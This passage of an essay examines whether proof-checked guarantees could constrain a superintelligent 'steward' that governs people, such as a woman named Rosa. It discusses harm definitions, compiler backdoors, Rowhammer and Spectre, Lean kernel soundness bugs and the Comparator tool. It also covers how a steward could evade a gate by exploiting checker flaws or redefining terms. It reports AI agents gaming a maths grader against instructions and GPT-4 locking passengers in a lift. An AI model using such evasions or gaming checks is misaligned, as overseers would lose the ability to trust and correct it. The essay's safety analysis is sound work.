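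"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" formalizes an Act that is fairly self-contained and mostly free of vague language, yet the Act was still hard to formalize. If someone finds an abandoned newborn in the United Kingdom, the Act presumes, unless someone shows the contrary, that the baby was born there to a qualifying parent. In ordinary logic, adding facts never invalidates a valid proof, but here a single birth certificate can overturn the conclusion. The program therefore has to treat a failure to show the contrary as a fact. A steward that ran the archives could cause that failure by withholding records.

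The Act also requires an adult who applies for citizenship to be "of good character". No set of rules can determine whether someone is, so a person has to give the program the answer before it can continue. A proof about such a program would show that its conclusion follows from that answer, whoever gave it.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought careful drafting could not remove this kind of gap. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that general words have an "open texture", which means they apply clearly to familiar cases but leave others undecided. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out a toy car with an electric motor. Hart's explanation was that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and so they haven't fully decided what they want. If no such toy has come up, they haven't weighed a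 child's pleasure in it against the quiet of the park. Lon Fuller, an American critic of Hart, doubted that even the familiar cases are clear. He asked whether the rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial.

A superintelligence could do much to address the first of Hart's reasons by listing a billion cases in advance, but it couldn't calculate the answer to a choice that people have not yet made. It could ask them, but the way it asked would affect what they chose, which is the problem raised by Rosa and the letters. It would also keep creating new cases. For example, if it made a working copy of Rosa's mind, no land register would show whether the copy owned half the house. Hart recognised that lawmakers can gain certainty by fixing a word's meaning now, but that they then decide future cases blindly. A formal specification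 fixes the meaning of every word in it, with the same result.

### What counts as harm?

Designers could forbid the steward to harm anyone instead of listing rights. In Omohundro's long-term vision, people have complete freedom as long as they don't harm other people or the infrastructure, so a great deal depends on how "harm" is defined.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to state a protection precisely, inspired by Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Its main instruction, "dont-disturb", forbids an agent to make a condition false if it was true at the start. The condition might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. Suppose an agent is told to free disk space and considers deleting a research paper. If the paper has no copy, the agent works out that deleting it would break the condition.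 It then copies the paper to tape first or looks for another plan, and refuses the order if there is none. A weaker instruction, "restore", lets the agent make the condition false temporarily, as long as it makes it true again by the end.

The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about its starting situation, that its actions have fully predictable results, and that nothing else changes the world. If results are uncertain, a steward told never to disturb the condition "Rosa is alive" could not run a train, because every journey has some chance of killing a passenger. A limit on risk would solve this, but someone would have to choose the limit. If other people can also change things, the steward can persuade Rosa to delete her own files. Weld and Etzioni ended by asking how to weaken these assumptions and whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm.

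A more careful definition came from Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- She ends up worse off than a default level of well-being.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default separates harm from a failure to help. Someone who decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs has not harmed him, because the friend had no reason to expect them. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility an advantage, because reasonable people disagree about such cases and the definition shows exactly where they disagree.

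That is useful in a courtroom, but to define a right against a steward, we mostly need to settle what the default is. Suppose Rosa's well-being is 0.8 in her house and 0.6 in a flat that the steward offers instead. Evicting her is harmful if the default is 0.8 and harmless if it is 0.5, so choosing 0.8 amounts to deciding that she has a right to the house.

The list of alternatives matters too. In another of their examples, a self-driving car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence instead, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer's model contains only two options, the fence and the worse collision. Under that model the car harmed Bob, but not "strictly", because harm is strict only when the alternative would have been no worse for him. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if he had been warned, and adding that option makes the harm strict. A steward that wrote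 its own list of options could leave out the ones in which Rosa keeps her house.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead defines harm by comparing what an agent did with a default *action*. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under this definition. Likewise, a steward could evict Rosa by the standard procedure, and if that procedure were the default, the eviction would not count as harm.

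Comparing outcomes person by person can also produce circular rankings. Under the simplest counterfactual definition, a treatment harms a patient if she would have done better without it. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) test this definition on invented tuberculosis outcomes, ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
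| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on nothing. If a steward were allowed to make any change that helped at least as many people as it harmed, it could therefore reach a result in two reforms that the same rule would have blocked as a single reform. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which can't produce this kind of cycle. If the ranks are used as scores, all three options average 3.5. But someone then has to decide how many cures make up for a death. Their example doesn't refute the definition by Beckers and colleagues, which also uses a default.

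### A few crude prohibitions

Even if a steward needs only a short list of rules against the worst things, those rules may be hard to state precisely. The nonprofit AI Futures Project tried something similar in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 and covered in Axios' *First look* (2026). Its rules for settling space include bans on torture and slavery, which hardly anyone would oppose. Yet the scenario's supplement on space says that advanced superintelligence might have to think hard to find the precise bounds. It is unclear, for example, which experiences count as negative, or whether an experience is excusable if a very good life requires it. A steward that settled these questions would be defining the crimes it was forbidden to commit. The project also acknowledged in an online discussion that making AI systems good enough at philosophy to do this may be very difficult and may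 not happen by default.

Designers could avoid having to specify precise bounds by drawing the line well short of them. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests accepting many more false alarms than missed dangers and permitting only what is fairly sure to be safe, much as people avoid acts that might be illegal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) similarly notes that "harm" is a vague predicate, but that designers can often find a simpler proxy for it. It ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every situation. Hand-written rules for a few manageable properties are at level 3.

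For Rosa, such rules might forbid the steward's machines from crossing the boundary of any registered home, touching any person, or reducing anyone's registered savings. These rules depend on map coordinates, contact sensors and a ledger. They also have no exception for consent, so the steward gains nothing directly by persuading her to consent. Similarly, legal systems refuse to recognise a contract in which a person sells herself into slavery, even if she signed it willingly.

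Rules this strict would keep the steward's fire engines out of burning houses and stop its surgeons from operating. If its machines performed ten million useful tasks a day near people and the gate wrongly blocked one in a thousand, it would make ten thousand mistakes a day, some of them fatal. People would soon demand exceptions for emergencies and for patients who agree to surgery, and the rules would then have to define "emergency" and "agree".

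Prohibitions also don't oblige the steward to do anything. If it runs all the farms, it can stop deliveries and let Rosa starve without touching her. A rule that it must deliver 2,000 calories a day to every registered address would help, and a machine could check most of it. A comparable rule for her privacy, her children's education or her say in how the steward governs would be much harder to write.

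Forethought expects rogue actors to find loopholes in a code that is too minimal. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* similarly concedes that guarantees of its kind wouldn't stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding "devious edge cases". Forethought also fears that a code that is too expansive and too hard to change would prevent moral progress.

A short list would still be worth having because, if it held, it would rule out massacre by machine, forced eviction and plain theft, which are among the worst things that governments have done to people. It would do far less to protect Rosa's ability to run her own life. The steward could persuade her neighbour to buy her house and then do whatever the steward asked. It could also buy the only road to the house.

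## What can still go wrong after a proof has been accepted?

Suppose people agree on a few crude prohibitions, word them correctly, and a proof checker accepts a proof that Rosa's gate enforces them. The proof is about a mathematical model of the gate, but the steward will face a physical machine. The proof guarantees the machine's behavior only if the checker, the compiler, the chips and the rest of the trusted base work correctly, and engineers have seen every one of these layers fail.

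### Abstract programs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer described the general problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof derives its conclusion from axioms, so it gives certainty only about things the axioms define. A program can be one of those things if we treat it as text for an abstract machine on which subtraction works by definition. Once the program is loaded into a real computer, it becomes part of a physical process, and only testing and experience can show whether that process follows the axioms.

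Ten computer scientists signed a letter of protest to the magazine that printed Fetzer's article. A calmer reply was that his point applies to all applied mathematics. An engineer can prove that a bridge will stand only if she assumes that the steel is as strong as its label says and that the wind stays below a certain speed. Inspectors then know what to measure. Software verification similarly gives people a list of assumptions to check.

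A recent project on the Python programming language supports both sides. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy 4,071 functions from the program that runs almost all Python code into Lean, a language for writing machine-checked proofs. The agents then proved theorems about the copies. Each copy was checked against its original only by testing tens of thousands of inputs, while a function of one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion. Fetzer would point out that the theorems are only about the copies. But the work produced 418 bug reports about the real Python, including about 55 for bugs that can crash it or corrupt its memory.

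The comparison with a bridge is weak in one respect, which matters more for a steward than for Python. Unlike wind acting on a bridge, a steward that wanted to get past the gate would deliberately attack whichever assumption was easiest to break, including any that nobody had thought to write down.

### A trap in the compiler

A proof about a program usually covers its source code, which people can read. The processor runs the compiled version, which hardly anyone reads. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could exploit this:

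1. He changes a compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that he knows.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles *itself*, it puts both changes into the new copy.
3. He compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the original source code.

Anyone can now read all the source code for both programs without finding anything wrong. The trap survives in the compiled compiler, which inserts it into each new version of itself. Similarly, a correct proof could show that the source code of Rosa's gate requires her signature, while the compiled gate also accepts the steward's.

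David A. Wheeler developed an answer called diverse double-compiling, first in a 2005 paper and then in his doctoral thesis. It requires a second, unrelated compiler, which can be old and slow. People use this second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. This produces a new compiler that should do what the source code describes, and they use it to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no trap and its makers built it from that source code in the usual way, the final result should match it byte for byte. If the suspect compiler has a trap, the final result won't, and the two files will differ.

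This works only if the second compiler doesn't contain the same trap. People who expected a steward would benefit from locking some old compilers and computers in a vault beforehand. A match also shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, which somebody still has to read or prove correct.

The developers of CompCert, a compiler for the C language, proved most of it correct. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. They found errors in CompCert too, but none in its verified optimisation steps, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in its optimisation steps. After CompCert's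 developers fixed those errors, about six years of processor time turned up no further wrong translations. This is strong evidence that verification works. But the developers still build CompCert with an ordinary compiler, which leaves it open to Thompson's attack.

### Where the proofs stop

Researchers who have looked for bugs in verified systems have mostly found them just outside what the proofs cover. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems that spread work across several computers. By reading and testing the code, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code between the verified part and the operating system, three were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools. None were in the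 protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although protocol bugs are common in unverified systems.

A small mismatch between a proof's assumptions and the real system can cause a bug. Suppose a proof about a payment program assumes that every message arrives exactly once. If the network delivers "pay £200" twice, £400 leaves the account even though every verified line worked as intended.

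An experiment from April 2026 had a similar result on a newer system. Ten AI agents had written a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of up to a gigabyte always gives back the original. Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack this version, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Sixteen programs then ran the library 105,823,818 times on malformed data over about 19 hours.

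The agent found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files, where a tiny file with a false size in its header could crash the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that allocates memory to running programs. This bug is more serious because it affects other Lean programs too, and it was in every version of Lean released so far. The verified code itself had no memory errors. That is encouraging for a defender of Rosa's gate, but the gate could still fail in any part the engineers leave unproved.

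### Chips, lamps and stopwatches

Chips also don't always behave as their manuals specify. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely reported that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. A table inside the chip had missing entries. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374, when the answer is 1.33382. Intel estimated that a random division would go wrong about once in nine billion times, but anyone who knew which numbers triggered the fault could get a wrong answer every time. For the same reason, many low estimates of fault rates offer little reassurance when an adversary can choose the inputs.

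Other faults come from physics rather than design mistakes. Yoongu Kim and colleagues found in 2014 that repeatedly reading the same row of memory cells could flip bits in neighbouring rows. This effect, now called Rowhammer, appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. It lets a program change data it has no permission to write, using only permitted reads.

In 2003, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel wrote a Java program that passed every safety check but that almost any memory error would turn into an attack. They heated the computer's memory with a lamp to cause errors. A single flipped bit in the program's data had about a 70% chance of letting it take over the software meant to contain it. They pointed out that the same approach would work against proof-carrying code. Error-correcting memory is a good defence against errors caused this way.

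A chip can work as its manual specifies and still leak its owner's secrets. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long its operations take. Processor manuals generally specify the correct results but little about timing, so a proof based on the manual usually doesn't cover it. A gate could calculate every answer correctly and still reveal Rosa's signing key to anyone who can measure its timing accurately enough.

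Designers can respond by adding error correction, shielding and random delays to the gate, and by extending the model to cover each effect they know about. But they can't model an effect that nobody has discovered. A superintelligence with its own laboratories might understand the physics of the gate's chips better than the people who made them.

### Proof checkers under attack

The proof checker was supposed to be the safest layer because its kernel is small and it only has to check each step of a proof mechanically. But it can have a soundness bug, a flaw that lets it accept a proof of something false. One such proof can be used to prove any other claim. For example, if a checker accepts that 0 = 1, multiplying both sides by 200 gives 0 = 200, so it would also accept a proof that a program that takes £200 from Rosa's account takes nothing.

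Even a perfect checker relies on logical rules that could, in principle, contradict one another. Few mathematicians worry about this. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that logicians can translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. Errors in the checker's code are a more practical worry. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) explains that ordinary testing is poor at finding soundness bugs because they are rare and usually occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong.

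AI systems have turned out to be good at finding bugs in proof checkers. In March 2026 the researcher Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to find seven soundness bugs in Rocq, an older proof checker formerly called Coq. The search found none in Lean's official kernel, but on 22 July Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has found an exception, including Kumar, but Lean accepted his proof because of a bug in its kernel. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026),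 Gopinathan isolated the bug and reported it on 28 July, and the Lean team pushed a fix within an hour.

More bugs followed, several of which Daniel Selsam at OpenAI found with the company's internal models. In September the security company Trail of Bits reported a different kind of flaw, which it had found while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. A user could get one answer from each and use the contradiction to prove anything. The trick works only when a proof relies on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance among the proof's assumptions, so the kernel was not at fault. A Lean developer opened a fix for the memory problem in about 90 minutes, and the team merged it about three hours after the report. The remaining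 mismatch took five days to fix. The flaw had been in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

So far, people have deliberately looked for these flaws. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to. De Moura nevertheless calls the kernel's soundness essential for AI safety in his slides *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, arguing that agents that learn by trial and error will exploit every shortcut. A steward that wanted something the gate forbade would have a stronger motive to exploit such flaws than a mathematician's assistant would.

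### A second opinion

De Moura's main answer is to have several independent checkers examine the same proof, so that a false proof has to get past all of them. Lean users most often add nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote separately in another programming language. The table lists some of the flaws the Lean team fixed in the summer of 2026 and shows whether another checker would have helped.

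| Where the flaw was | Fix released | Would another checker have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, the Collatz bug | 28 July | Yes, an up-to-date nanoda |
| Official kernel, its reuse of earlier comparisons | 21 August | Yes, nanoda |
| Official kernel, its test for whether an expression is a statement | 21 August | Not nanoda, which accepted the same false proof |
| Lean's runtime, its memory management | 21 August | Yes, if it didn't use Lean's runtime |
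| An outside library for arithmetic with large numbers | 21 August | Yes, if it didn't use that library |

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), Lawrence Paulson, whose proof assistant Isabelle is a rival to Lean, wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car that doesn't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that the second checker nanoda caught all the further kernel mistakes that Selsam had found. Paulson argues more convincingly that kernels should contain far fewer rules and derive everything else from them, since the Collatz bug was in a complicated feature that he thinks a kernel doesn't need. That advice suits a gate, because a checker that only has to confirm spending limits could be much simpler than the one mathematicians want, which has to handle all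 of mathematics.

An extra checker helps only insofar as it makes different mistakes from the others. Suppose each of three checkers would accept one false proof in a thousand. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only one false proof in a billion. But if there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they share a flaw that makes them accept a false proof, the chance that all three accept it is about one in ten thousand, and adding 30 more checkers with the same flaw hardly changes that.

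Checkers can share a flaw for several reasons. Carneiro's lean4lean had the Collatz bug because he had adapted that part from the official kernel. Two programmers working separately can misread the same difficult rule. Checkers can also depend on the same runtime, arithmetic library or model of chip. As AI writes more of this software, one model could make the same mistake in every checker, or plant it deliberately.

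The one-in-a-billion figure also assumes that false proofs turn up at random, and Kumar's didn't. A week-old version of nanoda accepted it too, because of a second, unrelated bug that Bailey had already fixed. According to Lean's (2026) release notes, one proof can exploit unrelated bugs in two checkers at once. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that his AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A steward could look for such combinations deliberately. Using many checkers makes its search harder, but the gate is safe only if there is no false proof that all of them accept.

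Mathematicians can rule out much of this by proving that the checker is correct. De Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* on 15 October that Lean now included a checker with such a proof, called con-leche. Claude wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche can never accept a contradiction, as long as set theory is consistent. Con-leche can check Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

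Con-leche still has its own trusted base. Lean's compiler and runtime could have bugs, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same method. People can run both versions to catch such bugs, since Rust's compiler is unlikely to have the same bug as Lean's. The official kernel, which had needed many repairs that summer, checked con-leche's own proof. An honest proof would be very unlikely to rely by accident on a bug still in that kernel. If a steward had written the proof, people would have less reason to assume that any such reliance was accidental.

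### Nobody left to ship the fix

The Lean team handled all this very well. People who found bugs reported them, developers fixed the worst within hours, and users installed the new versions. A false proof of the Collatz conjecture also does no lasting harm, because mathematicians can withdraw it. But one false proof might be enough to let a bulldozer through Rosa's gate, and fixing the bug an hour later would not undo the damage to the house.

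A steward would be no more likely to report a flaw in the gate's checker than a flaw in its own commitment scheme. If people found the flaw first, they would need some way to replace the checker, and whoever could do that could also install a checker that accepted everything. The steward might also report a real bug and offer a repair that contained a subtler one. Sealing the checker would prevent harmful replacements, but then nobody could patch it, as with The DAO's contract.

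People would also need to be able to repeat the checks themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post, describes how Anthropic asked him to look at a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Anthropic therefore supplied both the proof and the machine that checked it. That was harmless in mathematics, but people who checked a steward's proof on the steward's own computer would learn very little. De Moura reports that one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines and that Lean's users are proposing libraries of more than a billion. He adds that the current way of running outside checkers can't cope with that size. Proofs for a gate should therefore be short enough for people to check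 on hardware they already own.

How quickly people would notice a false proof is disputed. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-generated proof would hide a flaw from experienced Lean users for at least 48 hours. Max thinks it will happen, because training rewards models for cheating successfully. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but is betting that Lean users have enough ways to inspect a suspicious proof to expose it sooner. Even if Thomas is right, exposing the flaw depends on an active community of experts, and someone would still need to act on what they found.

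The best time to look for flaws is before a steward exists, while people can still repair whatever they find. They could decide when to stop looking with a method that biologists use to estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 20 bugs in a checker, a second team finds 10, and 8 of those are on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10 bugs, which suggests that it found about 80% of all the bugs. That would put the total at about 25, and the teams have found 22 different bugs between them, so about 3 remain. But the method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find. A bug that only a superintelligence could find would be on neither list, and the estimate would not include it.

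## Could a superintelligence keep the wording of a guarantee and change its meaning?

A steward might not need a bug to get around a guarantee. Suppose the checker is flawless, the chips work as specified, and the gate enforces, word for word, the rule that nobody may take Rosa's house without her consent. The rule stops protecting her if "house", "consent" or "Rosa" comes to mean something else. Someone could change the definitions the rule relies on without changing its wording. The world could change until the words no longer refer to the same things. Or whoever applies the rule could start to interpret it differently. This can happen even if the words were clear when people adopted them.

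### An unchanged sentence with new definitions

Nearly every term in a formally proved theorem is defined somewhere else. Suppose the theorem about Rosa's gate is "every transfer has a valid signature from the owner". Originally, a signature is valid only if it matches the owner's key and the exact text of the request. If someone changes the definition so that any string of 64 characters is valid, the wording of the theorem stays the same, its proof gets easier, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. The steward can then forge Rosa's signature with any 64 characters.

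AI agents have already done something like this. Clark reports in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 formal mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. Their instructions forbade any attempt to get around the verification. In just under an hour they correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that changing the notation could make the automatic grader accept false solutions. Accepted solutions went into a library that every agent could read, so the trick spread, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

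Nine of the agents were exploiters, who used the trick readily, and five were converts, who hesitated and then gave in to competitive pressure. A solved problem disappeared from the list, so an honest agent could work on a real proof and then find that a cheat had already taken the credit. Some agents also saw the fakes accepted and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Another 24 were whistleblowers, who refused to cheat and objected, and the remaining 62 never noticed.

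The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats 24 to 14. They warned other agents, filed bug reports and proposed repairs, and one went on strike. This didn't stop the cheating, because nobody was reading the complaints as they came in, and the agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise whoever submitted it. People with a perfect log of a steward's breaches but no way to penalise the steward would be in a similar position. The researchers could at least discard the false results afterwards.

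The remedy for altered definitions is to fix the statement, and everything it depends on, before anyone offers a proof. *Comparator*, a tool that Lean's developers built to support AI mathematics competitions, works like this:

1. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in a trusted file, called the challenge.
2. The other party supplies a second file with the same statement and a proof. Comparator processes it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to keep a program from tampering with the rest of the computer.
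3. Comparator checks that every definition the statement relies on is the same in both files, and that the proof uses only axioms the challenger has permitted.
4. Lean's kernel checks the proof. The user can have the separate checker nanoda check it too.

The altered definition of a valid signature would fail at step 3. Comparator still relies on the sandbox, the operating system and hardware beneath it, and at least one of the checkers. It also assumes that the challenge itself is correct and that the user hasn't already compiled the other party's file, which could have secretly rewritten the challenge. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Comparator checks only the first.

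Blanks in the statement are a particular danger. Comparator's documentation describes a challenge with a blank to be filled with "true" or "false", depending on whether the Riemann hypothesis holds. A solver could write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove, in one line, that the hypothesis holds exactly when it holds. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge has blanks. A charter that let the steward enter Rosa's house "in an emergency, as later defined" would have such a blank.

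People who expected a steward could write the challenge file beforehand and keep many copies. But its definitions must eventually end, usually in something a machine can read, such as an entry in a register of persons. Comparator can confirm that "person" still means an entry in that register, but not that the register still lists everyone it should.

### When the world outgrows the words

In computer science, an ontology is the set of things that a model of the world contains. Suppose an AI uses classical physics to model the world, and its goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms. The goal hasn't changed, but the AI can no longer tell what would satisfy it. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis.

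De Blanc proposed translating the goal automatically, using whichever translation lets the AI's old and new models of the world best predict each other's results. In a test, an AI believed it was in a corridor with four positions and wanted to stand at the right-hand end, then learned that there were five positions. The translation matched the ends of the old corridor with the ends of the new one, so the AI would still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But it divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. An AI that had wanted to stand in the second position would therefore have valued the middle about half as much as its original goal. A steward that translated a charter this way might conclude that someone was half a person. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it isn't practical for large models.

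Suppose a charter written today forbids the steward to end any person's existence and gives every person one vote. The drafters don't define "person" because every definition they can think of gives the same count. Eighty years later, computers can run copies of human minds and merge two minds into one. Rosa has her mind copied and later considers merging with her neighbour Omar.

| Meaning of "person" | The steward deletes Rosa's copy | The steward makes 10,000 copies of a supporter | Rosa and Omar merge into one mind and give up their bodies |
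|---|---|---|---|
| A living human body | Allowed | No new votes | Two persons have died |
| A running human mind | Forbidden | 10,000 new votes | There is one person fewer, but it is unclear who has gone |
| All versions of one human being, counted together | Allowed while another version of Rosa exists | No new votes | Two persons share a mind and have two votes |

All three definitions fit every case the drafters had encountered, so the old records don't show which is right. The steward could choose whichever definition suited it and still follow the charter to the letter. Under the first, it could persuade everyone to move into computers, and the charter would then protect nobody. Under the second, the steward could win every election by copying its supporters.

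*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a similar point about the written principles that companies use to train AI models. It argues that as people use the models, the practical meaning of words such as "harm" and "honesty" changes, while the text stays fixed.

Some concepts can survive a change of model. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved that a faithful translation is guaranteed to exist when a concept meets two conditions. It must be possible to work out the concept from each of several parts of the world alone, and the concept must account for everything those parts have in common. Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Every corner of the container has the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the details of one corner give no further information about another. Any model that makes the same predictions about the corners, and explains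 what they have in common, must then contain enough information to work out the temperature. De Blanc's AI may therefore be able to resolve its crisis by translating such concepts into its new model.

Personal identity passes these tests fairly well today, because Rosa's face, fingerprints and memories all identify the same woman. Once she has a copy, her fingerprints identify one body but her memories match two minds. Wentworth and Lorell note that sometimes no concept passes both tests. Their theorem also shows only that a faithful translation is possible, and a steward might not use it.

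### Plus and quus

Even if the definitions and the world stay the same, someone has to decide what a rule requires in the next case. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein described the paradox that a rule seems unable to determine any action, because every action "can be made out to accord with the rule".

Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein gave the paradox its best-known form, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* explains. Suppose Rosa, who has never added numbers of 57 or more, says that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum she had done before fits both rules. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can ask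 how she knows that "counting" didn't also have a strange meaning, and can ask the same about any further rule she cites.

A steward could similarly announce in 2090 that "house" in the charter has always meant a house until 2090 and a sandcastle afterwards. Everything the gate had done until then would be consistent with that definition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) surveys the replies. David Lewis held that Rosa more plausibly meant addition because adding is more natural than "quadding", which gives different answers for large numbers. John McDowell rejected the assumption that understanding a rule always involves interpreting it. Kripke found in Wittgenstein a solution that doesn't require a fact about Rosa to settle what she meant. Other people can say that she means plus if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and customers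 would soon correct a grocer who gave quus-like answers.

As a general doubt, the paradox applies just as much to traffic laws and recipes, which work well enough, so it is no special objection to built-in guarantees. A gate's chip will keep adding 68 and 57 in the same way whatever philosophers conclude. But if Kripke's solution is right, there is a practical threat. His solution relies on a community that can notice a deviant answer and object, and a steward can ignore the objections. Over several decades, the steward could also change how people talk, until its own reading became the ordinary one.

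Most disputes about rules are more ordinary than the quus example. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 was asked to operate a lift under Asimov's laws of robotics. Passengers had mentioned a strict lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple who seemed unaware of it asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe.

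The researchers also had five AI models judge real chatbot conversations against 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85%. Even occasional unusual answers could produce the first result. If each model independently gave an unusual answer one time in eight, all five would agree only about half the time. But for 85% disagreement, each would have to give an unusual answer about one time in three, which is a high rate for a right to equal treatment.

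Disagreement usually fell when the researchers told the models how to interpret a rule, for example by reading its words narrowly, but the effect varied from rule to rule. Even when judges agree, they can all be wrong. He and colleagues point out that courts have appeals to constrain interpretation, while AI training has nothing comparable. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that when principles conflict or none clearly applies, the real power lies with the annotators, the people who label examples for training. Under a charter, that power would go to whoever decides the hard cases, by default the steward.

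### Judges kept in storage

Designers could try to take the hard cases away from the steward by preserving judges who understand the charter as its drafters did. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggest that an institution could store one or more minds, either AI systems or human minds running on computers. For each unclear case, it would start a judge from the stored copy, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. Digital error correction could keep the copy exact for millions of years, so the judge's views would not have drifted.

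The judge would still have to learn about the new world, and what she learned might change her values. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose starting many copies of her and giving each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Rulings that depend on the order would be a warning sign. Copies could also advise on how to brief other copies, and less-informed copies could question better-informed ones to check whether the latter had abandoned a principle the original would never have given up. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting minds like this would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

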